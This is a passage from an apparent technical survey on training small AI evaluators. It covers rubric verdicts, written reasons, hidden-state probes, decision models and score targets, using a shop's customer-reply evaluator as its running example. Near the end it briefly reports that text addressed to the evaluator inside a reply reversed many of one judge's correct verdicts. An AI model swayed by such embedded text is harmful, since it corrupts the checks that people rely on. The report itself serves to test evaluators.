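*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator trained on human verdicts with written justifications. The paper's benchmark has 1,645 conversations that test how well models follow instructions. Experts wrote the prompts and, for each one, a rubric of up to 20 yes/no criteria.

To train the evaluator, annotators checked model responses against every criterion and wrote a reason for each verdict. In one example, a request for hiking recommendations, the trail names had to be bold, italic and underlined. The annotator wrote, "Headers are bolded but not italicized/underlined; format incorrect. Hence, No." The evaluator received the whole rubric in one request and was trained to write a reason and then a verdict for each criterion.

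He et al. fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on annotations for about 5,000 prompts, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts. During reinforcement learning, the evaluator wrote its own reasons and verdicts, and its reward was the share of verdicts that matched the human ones.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick before training | 0.515 |
| After fine-tuning on verdicts and justifications | 0.656 |
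| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, without extra training | 0.723 |

Fine-tuning raised F1 by 0.141 and reinforcement learning added another 0.072, which brought the evaluator level with o3-mini. The researchers didn't train a version without written reasons, so we can't tell how much the reasons contributed. Reinforcement learning also used more prompts, which may account for some of its gain. Maverick is a large model, so a much smaller evaluator might not improve as much.

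The reward in the second stage depended only on the verdicts, so the evaluator could receive the full reward for a correct verdict even if its reason was wrong or irrelevant.

### Do reasons make a trained evaluator more accurate?

Written reasons can give a small evaluator more to learn from, let it reason before it gives a verdict, show an output's author what to fix, and help people audit the labels. Evidence that they help in one of these ways doesn't show that they help in the others.

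The most direct comparison of training with and without reasons comes from Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*. A teacher wrote a short explanation and a score for each of several criteria, such as the accuracy, coherence and coverage of a summary. One small model learned to write similar explanations, and another learned to predict human ratings from the output and its explanation. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations, with this reward:

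R = log P(human rating | input, output, explanation)

P is the probability that the rating model assigns to the human rating, so an explanation scores higher if it makes that rating easier to predict. The table shows the Spearman correlation with human ratings on four tasks. The small models had 4 billion parameters for images and 9 billion for the other tasks.

| Method | News summaries | Success of attempts to get harmful answers | Readers' book ratings | Generated images |
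|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to give only a rating | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Trained to reason freely, then rate | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Trained on the teacher's explanations | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| The same, with explanations improved by reinforcement learning | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| The teacher itself | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Training the small model to copy the teacher's explanations helped on summaries and images, where the teacher was more accurate than a small model trained only on ratings. It slightly hurt on the other two tasks, where the teacher was less accurate. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but a team could compare the accuracy of the teacher and a ratings-only model before paying for thousands of explanations.

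The improved explanations gave the best results on every task. The small models trained on them also became more accurate than their teacher, which was possible because people had supplied the training ratings. The method uses two trained models, so it needs more computation than giving a rating alone. All four tasks used graded ratings, and yes/no verdicts on narrow criteria might benefit less.

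A team that wants its evaluator to explain its verdicts in use should include written reasons in the training data, even if they don't improve accuracy. *TLRD* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on tabular data with only labels often ignored requests for an explanation or gave malformed answers. When they did explain, their explanations were shallow and their accuracy fell sharply.

### Room to think

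Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested longer reasoning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores that their teacher, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers. Some of these judges gave only a score. Others learned to write out the teacher's reasoning before the score, and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

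Before this training, most of the models agreed much better with the teacher when they reasoned first. Training made the gap much smaller. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a score reached an alpha of 0.88 with the teacher, while an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned at length reached 0.89. Trained 8-billion-parameter judges were still clearly more accurate at choosing the better of two answers when they reasoned (94.8%) than when they did not (90.0%).

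The 8-billion-parameter judge's alpha rose with the length of the reasoning traces, from 0.80 with traces averaging 43 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to 0.86 with 200 tokens and 0.89 with 982. The version with the shortest traces also had about a quarter less training data, which may explain part of its lower score.

A judge can learn to reason without examples from a teacher, but the examples raised its agreement with the teacher, measured by alpha. With reinforcement learning alone, alpha was 0.85 for a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. When the judges first learned from the teacher's reasoning, it was 0.86 and 0.89. These figures don't show whether the judges became more accurate by human standards.

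The reason in the lamp record is only about 20 tokens long, which is enough to identify the fault but gives the evaluator little room to work through a difficult case. A single criterion may not need more. For difficult criteria, the shop can store longer reasoning for the evaluator to learn from and a separate one-sentence reason for staff.

Results for judges without special training are mixed. In the CheckEval experiments, SEEval's request for a short explanation before each grade barely improved accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy items. On hard items, weaker models became much less consistent, but some of the strongest stayed as consistent or became slightly more so. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that reasoning increased the benefit of a rubric for some judges and tasks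 but not others.

### Do the reasons reflect what drove the verdict?

A judge can give a sensible reason for a verdict it reached because of something else. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this with five open judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed the judges pairs of summaries with the same content in different words, and labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. When they reversed the labels, the judges changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time.

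The labels could also affect a judge's reasons without changing its verdict. By an automatic measure of wording, about 43% of Mistral-7B's reasons matched the misleading labels, compared with 0–10% for three of the other judges.

Tapwal and colleagues reduced the problem by making judges collect evidence first. The judge wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the texts, and could not edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone. When the labels changed, judges using this method changed their verdicts only 5–22% of the time. Padding one summary with extra words raised its chance of winning by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 4–11 points under the ordinary prompt.

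Asking judges to consider the criteria without locking their notes did not help. They still changed 76–82% of their verdicts, and padding had a larger effect of 9–14 points. However, the verdict comes before the explanation in the printed prompt for this version, so it was not a fair test of giving reasons first. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals, and stronger judges may behave differently.

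The shop could require every reason to quote the relevant words from the reply, and use software to check that those words appear there. This would catch invented quotations, but it wouldn't prove that the quoted words determined the verdict.

Reversing the criterion is a more direct test. If the evaluator says the lamp reply fails "Claims nothing beyond the policy", it should say the same reply meets "Makes at least one claim beyond the policy". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed HealthBench criteria this way for 1,000 conversations. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of pairs in the Gemma set and 32.2% in the Llama set. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, but some failures may still come from poor rewrites.

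### Reasons as advice

A reason can be true but still be poor advice if it leaves out other problems with the reply. Suppose a reply promises a three-day refund and free return postage, neither of which is in the policy. If the evaluator mentions only the three-day refund, removing that promise won't make the reply pass, because the postage promise is still there.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested explanations of requests that had been denied for more than one reason. When judges were asked whether the explanations were correct, they approved nearly all of them, including many that would not have helped. Asking whether acting on the explanation would work was much more informative. On this question, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

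The shop can test a written reason by making the correction it suggests and running the evaluator again on the corrected reply. If the verdict is still "no", either the reason left out another fault or the evaluator was responding to something else. A person has to read the corrected reply to tell which.

### Auditing the labels

A written reason lets a reviewer check a verdict quickly, as with the lamp reply, but it can also persuade the reviewer to accept a wrong verdict. This risk is lower if reviewers label some examples before they see the existing verdict and reason.

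Automatic checks can remove uninformative reasons. The test in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) accepts a judge's reason only if it identifies a specific and substantial difference between two answers. It rejects statements such as "Answer A is better" and points about formatting. An equivalent check for yes/no criteria would require the reason to state a specific fact about the output.

Such checks miss some bad reasons. Ghari and colleagues had a separate model accept or reject explanations according to whether they gave specific and relevant evidence. When the researchers replaced parts of each explanation with generic text, the model still accepted 68% of the altered explanations for summaries, 34% for harmful requests and 85% for book ratings. Some useful evidence remained in these explanations, so accepting them was not always a mistake. The model also accepted explanations copied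 from the teacher about as often as the improved ones, even though the improved ones led to better ratings, so a reason that reads well may do little to help the evaluator.

Labelling each item more than once shows where the human verdicts are uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 72 of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed with one another in 62 cases. But on HealthBench's yes/no criteria, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of 12 confident errors. With only one label per item, a team couldn't tell a clear mistake from a disputed case.

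For each criterion, the shop should have two people independently label a random sample of the records and a third person settle any disagreements. Rechecking only the cases where a person and the teacher disagree takes less work, but it misses mistakes they both make. If labellers often disagree about a criterion, the shop should rewrite it before collecting more labels.

### Choosing which examples to label

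A random sample may contain too few failures to train or test an evaluator well. If 1% of replies contradict themselves, 2,000 random replies will contain about 20 contradictory ones. If an evaluator caught 16 out of 20 in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 58% to 92%. If it caught 80 out of 100, the interval would be about 71% to 87%.

The shop can find more failures by searching complaints and replies that staff have corrected. It should also include borderline cases, such as a reply that gives the 30-day limit but not when it starts, and label each with the verdict the rubric requires. He et al. collected difficult cases for their benchmark by keeping only prompts on which a model's final response broke an instruction. The shop still needs a separate random sample to estimate how common each failure is in normal use.

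Staff can also create failures by editing good replies, but the edits may reveal the answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned two small judges to find the step that caused an AI agent to fail. Before training, they found it in 5.5% and 51.4% of cases. Afterwards, both found it in at least 310 of 311 held-out cases, which came from task groups absent from the training data. Further tests showed that judges with near-perfect scores could be relying on a cue in the records.

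If the shop creates every unsupported claim by adding a sentence to the end of a reply, the evaluator may learn to reject replies with an extra sentence there. Staff should therefore add harmless sentences to some good replies, vary where they put the errors, and keep a set of real failures for testing.

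## Training a small evaluator on the verdicts

The shop now has several thousand labelled records and wants to train a small model, perhaps with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to give the same kind of verdicts on new replies. It first has to decide how to get a verdict out of the model, because that choice determines what the model learns to predict and which loss (the measure of error that training reduces) to use.

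### Three ways to get a verdict

A language model processes text in layers, and for every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. A team can take the verdict from the finished text, the probabilities or the hidden state.

**Generated text.** The prompt contains the customer's question, the policy, the reply and one criterion. The model writes a reason and then "Yes" or "No", and software finds the verdict in the text. Training uses the next-token loss:

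L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

xₜ is the t-th token of the recorded answer, so the loss falls as the model gives the recorded tokens a higher probability. Every token counts equally. If the reason is 20 tokens and the verdict is one, the verdict contributes one of the 21 terms, and a model can reduce its loss considerably by imitating the style of the reasons. A team can give the verdict extra weight or train on verdicts alone.

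**The probabilities of "Yes" and "No".** The model reads the same prompt but writes nothing. Software looks up the probabilities of the two words as the next token and compares them:

p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, p is 0.75. The verdict is yes when p is above a cut-off, usually 0.5, and p can also serve as a soft score. This works without any training, and software can always read the answer.

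**A classifier on the hidden state.** Researchers call this a probe. Software takes the hidden state h, often at the last token of the prompt, and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w has one weight for each number in the hidden state. The team trains only w and b and leaves the language model as it is. The loss is binary cross-entropy, where y is 1 for a recorded yes and 0 for a no:

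L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When p, the predicted probability of a yes, is 0.75, the loss is 0.29 if the recorded verdict is yes and 1.39 if it is no. The loss is largest for confident mistakes, such as 4.6 when p is 0.99 and the recorded verdict is no. A probe needs access to the hidden states, so it works only with a model that the team runs itself. Its output doesn't include an explanation, but the team can ask the same model to write one afterwards for each "no".

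A team that wants one continuous score can put a similar linear layer on the hidden state and train it with squared error, L = (ŝ − s)², where s is the recorded score and ŝ the predicted one. *MedGUIDE* (2025), which presents a benchmark of clinical decisions, trained a reward model this way on five quality scores and averaged the five squared errors.

### What each target teaches when qualities conflict

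The reply about the lamp was clear and mostly correct but invented a refund time. Suppose an untrained evaluator gives each of the six criteria a 0.9 probability of "yes". The cross-entropy is 0.11 for each of the five criteria the reply meets and 2.30 for the one it fails, so over 80% of the loss comes from the invented refund time. Training therefore mostly changes how the evaluator judges unsupported claims.

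If the recorded target is an overall score of 0.85 and the evaluator predicts 0.95, the squared error is 0.01. Training lowers the prediction, but the target doesn't show which part of the reply was at fault. The evaluator has to learn that from many replies. A target calculated as the share of criteria met is especially uninformative because, with six criteria, any of the 15 possible pairs of failed criteria gives 0.67.

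A careful person's overall score reflects how much each fault matters, which yes/no verdicts don't record. For example, if staff give 0.5 to replies that invent a refund time and 0.9 to replies that use a legal term, the evaluator can learn that the first fault is worse.

The losses also handle disagreement differently. Suppose half the staff would give the lamp reply 0.9 because the mistake is small, and half would give it 0.3 because the shop can't keep the promise. Squared error is lowest at the average, 0.6, which nobody gave. All of them would answer "no" to "Claims nothing beyond the policy", so the yes/no label is consistent. If people disagree about the verdict, and 70% say that a reply uses plain language, cross-entropy is lowest when p is 0.7. The next-token loss leads to the same probability, but a model that writes its most likely answer will print "Yes" every time, so its output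 won't show the disagreement.

### Small Qwen models as rubric judges

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the three ways of getting a verdict, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges. Each judge saw one question, one response and one criterion at a time.

The research team built two datasets. PointRubric has 1,042 general questions, each with six criteria and four responses of varied quality, which gives 25,008 verdicts. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions, each with 6 to 11 criteria and two responses, a reference answer and one from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o gave all the verdicts, so the study measures how well a small model reproduces GPT-4o's judgements. Team members checked 600 of the PointRubric verdicts and agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9%, after weighting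 the criteria by importance. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

The table shows macro-F1 on 300 held-out science questions. A judge that answers "yes" to everything scores below 0.5 on this measure.

| Model size | Generated text | "Yes"/"No" probabilities | Probe | Generated text after fine-tuning | Probe after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
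| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.607 | 0.796 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.708 | 0.828 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.673 | 0.845 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.642 | 0.861 |

The gap between 0.443 and 0.835 at 1.7 billion parameters is large, but the comparison favours the probe. Its classifier was trained on about 15,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts, while the untrained model was given none. The researchers also chose the probe's cut-off using labelled examples but fixed the cut-off for the "Yes"/"No" probabilities at 0.5. A model biased towards "yes" might rank the responses well and still put nearly all of them on the same side of 0.5, so part of the gap could come from a badly placed cut-off.

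The text-writing judges were fine-tuned on the same labels. This raised the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's generated verdicts to 0.708, still well below the probe's. The test put these judges at a disadvantage because they were fine-tuned on whole rubrics with lists of verdicts but tested on one criterion at a time.

On PointRubric, where every rubric has the same form, fine-tuning raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's weighted accuracy from 0.518 to 0.902, above the probe's 0.875, so a small model can learn to write accurate verdicts. But fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.888 to 0.846. It changed the probe's accuracy by at most 0.03 in either direction on both datasets, so there was little reason to fine-tune the underlying model when using a probe.

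A probe also needs few labels. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, macro-F1 on the science questions was 0.767 after training on 50 questions, 0.805 after 100 and 0.834 after 1,000. One hundred questions correspond to about 1,500 verdicts, and the shop could get that many by labelling 250 replies on six criteria.

Probes lost some accuracy on unfamiliar material. When the responses came from two other model families, macro-F1 fell to 0.741. In a separate test, a probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical rubrics. A probe trained on medical rubrics scored 0.702 on science ones, compared with 0.754 for a probe trained on science rubrics. Anyone who switches to a different assistant should therefore label some of its replies and recheck the evaluator.

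### A small judge as the source of rewards

Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train another model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered science questions, and a judge scored each answer against its rubric to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Only the judge varied between runs. GPT-4o scored the final models.

| Judge used in training | Final rubric score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 |
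| Probe, 0.6 billion | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.506 |
| Generated text, 8 billion | 0.594 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe gave the best result and took 2.3 hours of judging, compared with 25 hours for the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts. The training run was only about a fifth shorter, because judging takes up only part of it. GPT-4o's labels for this probe cost about $2.43.

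A more accurate judge did not always produce a better model. The 8-billion-parameter probe had the highest macro-F1, but the model trained with it had the lowest final score. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same high reward, which left reinforcement learning little basis for distinguishing them. The four probes' results also span 0.137, so a lead of 0.049 over the text-writing judge may not hold in repeated runs. That lead may also reflect the probe's training on GPT-4o's verdicts, which the text-writing judge did not receive.

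Because GPT-4o provided both the training labels and the final scores, the trained model might have learned to match GPT-4o's preferences rather than to do better science. Two other results suggest real improvement. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, people preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's in 72. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither test compared the probe with the larger judge.

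### Other evidence on probes and written verdicts

Two other studies also found that models' hidden states can be more informative than their answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained probes on small models to score solutions to mathematics and science problems. The probes were much more accurate than the same kind of model with an ordinary prompt, and nearly as accurate as large judges. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, examined Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 while they graded SummEval summaries. Probes that used only a few dozen internal features usually agreed with experts better than the models' reported grades did. These probes were trained on expert ratings, which also gave them an advantage.

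In Xie and colleagues' study, the prompt includes the criterion, so a new criterion needs no new probe, but each criterion needs a separate pass through the model. For a fixed rubric, a team can instead leave the criteria out of the prompt and train one probe for each. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* with five graded qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. They trained Qwen3 on about 95,000 preferences between answers, froze it, and then fitted each probe to the average of two teacher models' grades.

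One pass gives all five scores, and their average ranks the answers. The 8-billion-parameter version chose the better answer 68.1% of the time on average across four benchmarks. It was about 21 times as fast as AutoRubric, a method in which a language model writes out its judgements. The shop could use the same design with six yes/no probes, though it would need to train a new probe for each criterion it added.

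Teams that need written reasons can still train a small model to generate its verdicts, as the AdvancedIF researchers did with a much larger model. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher judged every criterion for pairs of answers from OpenRubrics, and the researchers kept only the judgements that matched the known preference between the two answers. The small model learned to judge a whole rubric in one pass.

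Training raised the small evaluator's accuracy on 1,500 new pairs from 86.3% to 93.2%. Yu and colleagues describe this as rubric-level accuracy. However, OpenRubrics records which answer was better, not whether each answer met each criterion, so the figure may be the share of pairs that the total scores ranked correctly. If so, individual verdicts could be wrong more than 7% of the time.

### The OpenHands critic

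The shop can label any replies it likes, but a company often doesn't know the result it cares about most for most outputs. Wang, Chen and colleagues faced this problem with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026). They wanted an evaluator, which they call a critic, to predict whether the agent's work would be useful.

The researchers divided 38,241 real conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent reported that it had finished. They measured success by code survival, the share of a segment's lines of code that remained when the user merged the final version. Only about 4% of the segments had this label, because many produced no code that the researchers could trace.

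Every segment could have labels for behaviour, however. The researchers defined 24 features, all yes/no except the user's general mood, which has three possible values. Thirteen features describe mistakes by the agent, such as misunderstanding the request or not testing its code. Nine describe the user's next message, including the user's mood and whether the user corrected the agent or asked it to undo the work. The other two cover technical failures such as a lost connection. OpenAI's o3 model labelled the features without seeing whether the code survived.

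The critic is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a layer that predicts the features and the outcome together. When a segment has no outcome label, the critic learns from the features alone. For the main version, the researchers turned code survival into a yes/no label that was "yes" only if every line survived, and trained on it with binary cross-entropy. They compared this critic with one trained only on outcomes.

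The main test used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real software bugs and automatic tests check the result. Two Claude models each made four attempts at each of 500 tasks. Choosing the right attempt could help only on the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| | Trained on outcomes | Trained on outcomes and features | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting code survival in real use (AUROC) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
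| Success when the critic picks one of eight attempts | 63.6% | 73.8% | 57.9% |
| Gain from stopping at the first attempt the critic accepts | 19.1 points | 17.7 points | – |
| Average attempts needed when stopping early | 1.76 | 1.35 | – |

The critic with the features picked a successful attempt in 10.2 percentage points more of these tasks, which is about 15 tasks, or 3% of the full set of 500. For early stopping, the agent made attempts one at a time until the critic scored one above 0.5. With the features, the agent made 83% fewer attempts than the maximum of eight, but it succeeded slightly more often with the critic trained only on outcomes. Early stopping is also a weak test of the features, since even a critic that was worse than random at picking from eight attempts gained 12.9 points.

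With the features, the critic's performance depended less on which model had written the code. When choosing from four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the outcome-only critic beat random choice by 7.0 points, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it was 8.1 points worse than random. The critic with features beat random choice by 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus. This is likely because the outcome-only critic had learned signs of success that applied only to some models' work, whereas skipping the tests is a bad sign whichever model does it.

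The yes/no features let the critic learn from far more data, since 150,290 training segments had features and only 4,266 had code-survival labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that yes/no features are better than another kind of label. An overall quality score from o3 on all 150,290 segments might have helped as much.

The researchers trained another pair of critics to predict whether users merged the agent's proposed changes. Adding features improved the choice among eight attempts on SWE-bench from 57.1% to 72.1%, but lowered the AUROC for predicting merges from 0.64 to 0.58.

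The method is still attractive for a company with little feedback. The shop may know whether a customer wrote again about the same problem for only a small share of replies, but it can label every reply on its six criteria and train one evaluator on both the labels and the customer feedback. The critic is also fast, taking about 1.1 seconds per segment to predict the features, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

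### Jev and Decider

In autumn 2026, several companies began to sell general-purpose classifiers, often called decision models, that a team can use without training its own. TypeSafe released Jev in September. Perplexity followed within weeks with Decider, an adapted Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and open weights. The user sends a text and one or more questions. Each question can be yes/no, multiple choice or a rating on a scale, and the model returns a probability for each permitted answer.

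Rao and Callison-Burch tested both on two sets of yes/no criteria with human labels: HealthBench and RiceChem, which covers students' chemistry answers.

| Accuracy on yes/no criteria | RiceChem | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |

Jev was significantly more accurate in three of these six comparisons with language models and never significantly less accurate. The four comparisons it clearly lost were all on graded criteria. On essays by English learners, for example, Jev matched the human grade 13.4% of the time, compared with 14–30% for the language models and 47.1% for the Decider. Jev and the language models usually gave lower grades than people did, possibly because the written scales didn't explain how strict the human raters were.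 Yes/no criteria may avoid some of this difficulty, though the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways.

Jev judged the study's 5,003 output-criterion pairs in 29 seconds for about six cents. It cost $0.042 per million input tokens and the Decider cost $0.02, with no charge for output tokens.

Jev costs much less than GPT-6 Astra but is worse at solving problems. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 4,850 judgements. Overall, Jev was 1.7 points less accurate, cost 277 times less and had a median response time of 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 for GPT-6 Astra. It was within three points of GPT-6 Astra when the verdict depended on information in the text, such as whether a source supports an answer. It was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the correct answer.

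Lack of reasoning seems to explain much of that gap. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, including the small Kev-4B, which reached 68.3% on JudgeBench with a checklist. A Qwen model of the same size reached 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it, but reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgement instead of less than one. A short reference answer written by GPT-5.6 also helped the decision models, and 11 of the 14 reached 90–93%, about as accurate as the best reasoning judges. The shop already gives similar help when it includes the policy in the prompt.

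Subramanian also compared an overall choice between two answers with a checklist of yes/no questions. On LLMBar, a test of following instructions, the checklist raised the accuracy of four of the weaker models by 8 to 17 points. For the five strongest models, it was significantly better in only one comparison across all the benchmarks. None of these models was trained on the checklist's verdicts, but the result fits CheckEval's earlier finding that judges that are poor at overall grading gain the most.

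The Decider and Jev both share many of their mistakes with language models. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when the Decider made its most confident errors on graded criteria, language models gave the same verdict 86.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% if the errors were independent. This limits the value of sending uncertain cases to a language model. Even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight, a combination that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

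Sending only uncertain cases to a stronger judge can still save money. Li, Miao and colleagues set a cut-off for Jev's confidence in advance and sent the less certain 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. In a later test on harder tasks, they had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 to match its accuracy, which cut the cost by only a quarter.

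A shop can try a decision model before training its own evaluator. If the model's verdicts match the staff's, a custom evaluator may not be worth the work. The shop would still need another model to write reasons, and it should check whether text addressed to the evaluator in a reply changes the verdict. In Subramanian's tests, adding such text to the wrong answer reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts but only 4.7% of the Decider's.

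### Small evaluators trained on scores

Teams were training small evaluators on both yes/no labels and continuous scores before rubrics became common. UniEval (2022) used a version of the language model T5 with less than a billion parameters. It turned each quality into a yes/no question, such as whether a summary was coherent, and used the relative probability of "Yes" as the score. Many of its negative training examples were deliberately damaged versions of good texts.

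UniEval remained competitive for some time. *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) compared evaluators on two sets of news summaries that people had checked for factual consistency. UniEval's average Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.575, compared with 0.236 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model without special training and 0.637 for GPT-4.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which Hugging Face released in 2024, predicts a score instead. Its developers wanted to find educational web pages for training language models. Llama 3 70B graded about 450,000 pages from 0 to 5, adding a point for each of five increasingly demanding conditions. The developers then trained a linear layer on top of a small frozen text model to predict the total, much like a probe with a continuous target. They used the classifier as a yes/no filter by keeping pages that scored at least 3. Because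 it was trained only on the total, its output doesn't show which conditions a page failed, as a checklist would.

Kartáč and colleagues built OpeNLGauge, an evaluator that generates its score as text. Five open models with 27 to 123 billion parameters looked for errors in the outputs of more than 100 systems and graded each output on a five-level scale from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". Another model merged their lists of errors. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the roughly 38,000 resulting examples to write explanations and a score.

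The researchers did not want a language model to have to write decimals, so they converted the average of the five grades to a 0–100 scale and rounded it to the nearest multiple of five. This probably lost little information, since the average of five grades from 1 to 5 can take only 21 values. The rounded scores also resemble those of untrained judges, which mostly chose multiples of five in Gondara and colleagues' experiment.

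The next-token loss doesn't account for how far a predicted score is from the recorded one. If the recorded score is 80, the loss doesn't treat 75 as a smaller mistake than 15, because both are the wrong text. Squared error does account for the distance. Yes/no verdicts avoid this problem because each question has only one wrong answer.

A small evaluator can also learn to give separate scores and an overall score together. For *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026), researchers at the video company Kuaishou trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on experts' grades from 1 to 4. The model graded viewers' comments on six qualities, including relevance and safety, and gave each comment an overall grade. A serious fault in any of four qualities capped the overall grade at 2, so it was not an average. Training reduced the average difference between the model's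 overall grade and the experts' from 0.58 to 0.35.

A second system had a separate evaluator for each quality and a reviewer that combined their reports. Its average error was 0.20, compared with 0.29 for separate evaluators without a reviewer, and the experts differed from one another by 0.12. The six individual grades were the same with and without the reviewer, so most of the improvement must have come from how the system combined them. The overall judgement therefore followed a rule that a simple average would miss, and the reviewer learned it from examples.

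### Training the same model on both kinds of target

None of these studies compares a small model trained on separate yes/no verdicts with the same model trained on a single continuous score for the same outputs. That comparison would show whether verdicts are better training targets. The two closest studies change the form of a single label, and their results conflict.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters to detect unsafe images, requests and replies. At every size, training on five levels of risk produced better detection than training on safe/unsafe labels. Adding a continuous score improved the results further.

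The graded labels contained more information than safe/unsafe labels. The researchers had derived the levels for requests and replies from the verdicts of three existing safety models, so the middle levels recorded where those models disagreed, which a safe/unsafe label does not record. A team with clear yes/no criteria and few disputed cases would gain less from extra levels.

The final SafeAtlas models also show that a continuous score doesn't require a continuous training target. A layer on top of the language model estimates the probability that the risk is above each of the four boundaries between levels. The researchers trained these four estimates with binary cross-entropy and combined them into a score from 0 to 100.

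The OpenHands researchers found the opposite. They compared the critic trained on a yes/no version of code survival with one trained to predict the exact share of surviving lines using squared error. Both used the same 4-billion-parameter model and data, and both also learned the 24 features. The yes/no critic picked a successful attempt in 73.8% of the 148 tasks, while the squared-error critic did so in 45.6%, which is worse than random. Another yes/no version, which counted a segment as successful if at least half its code survived, reached 72.1%.

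Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that predicting a number accurately is different from ranking attempts well. The squared-error critic may also have failed to learn, since its AUROC for code survival was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1 are small compared with cross-entropy, as in the lamp example, so the 24 feature losses could have influenced training much more than the continuous target did. Giving that target more weight might have changed the result. SWE-bench is also a pass/fail test, which suits a critic trained on a yes/no outcome.

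The shop could run the missing experiment cheaply. Staff would give several hundred replies six verdicts each and, separately, an overall score. The shop would store one small model's hidden states for those replies and use them to train six yes/no probes on the verdicts and one layer on the overall scores with squared-error loss. It would then test whether the probes or the layer better predicts other staff members' choices between pairs of new replies. Nearly all the expense would be in the labels, because the language model itself needs no training.

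## Turning yes/no answers into a score, and how finely it separates outputs

Staff can see what to fix from the six verdicts on a reply, but the shop also needs a single score to rank replies or set an alarm. Which of two replies ranks higher can depend on the rule that combines the verdicts.

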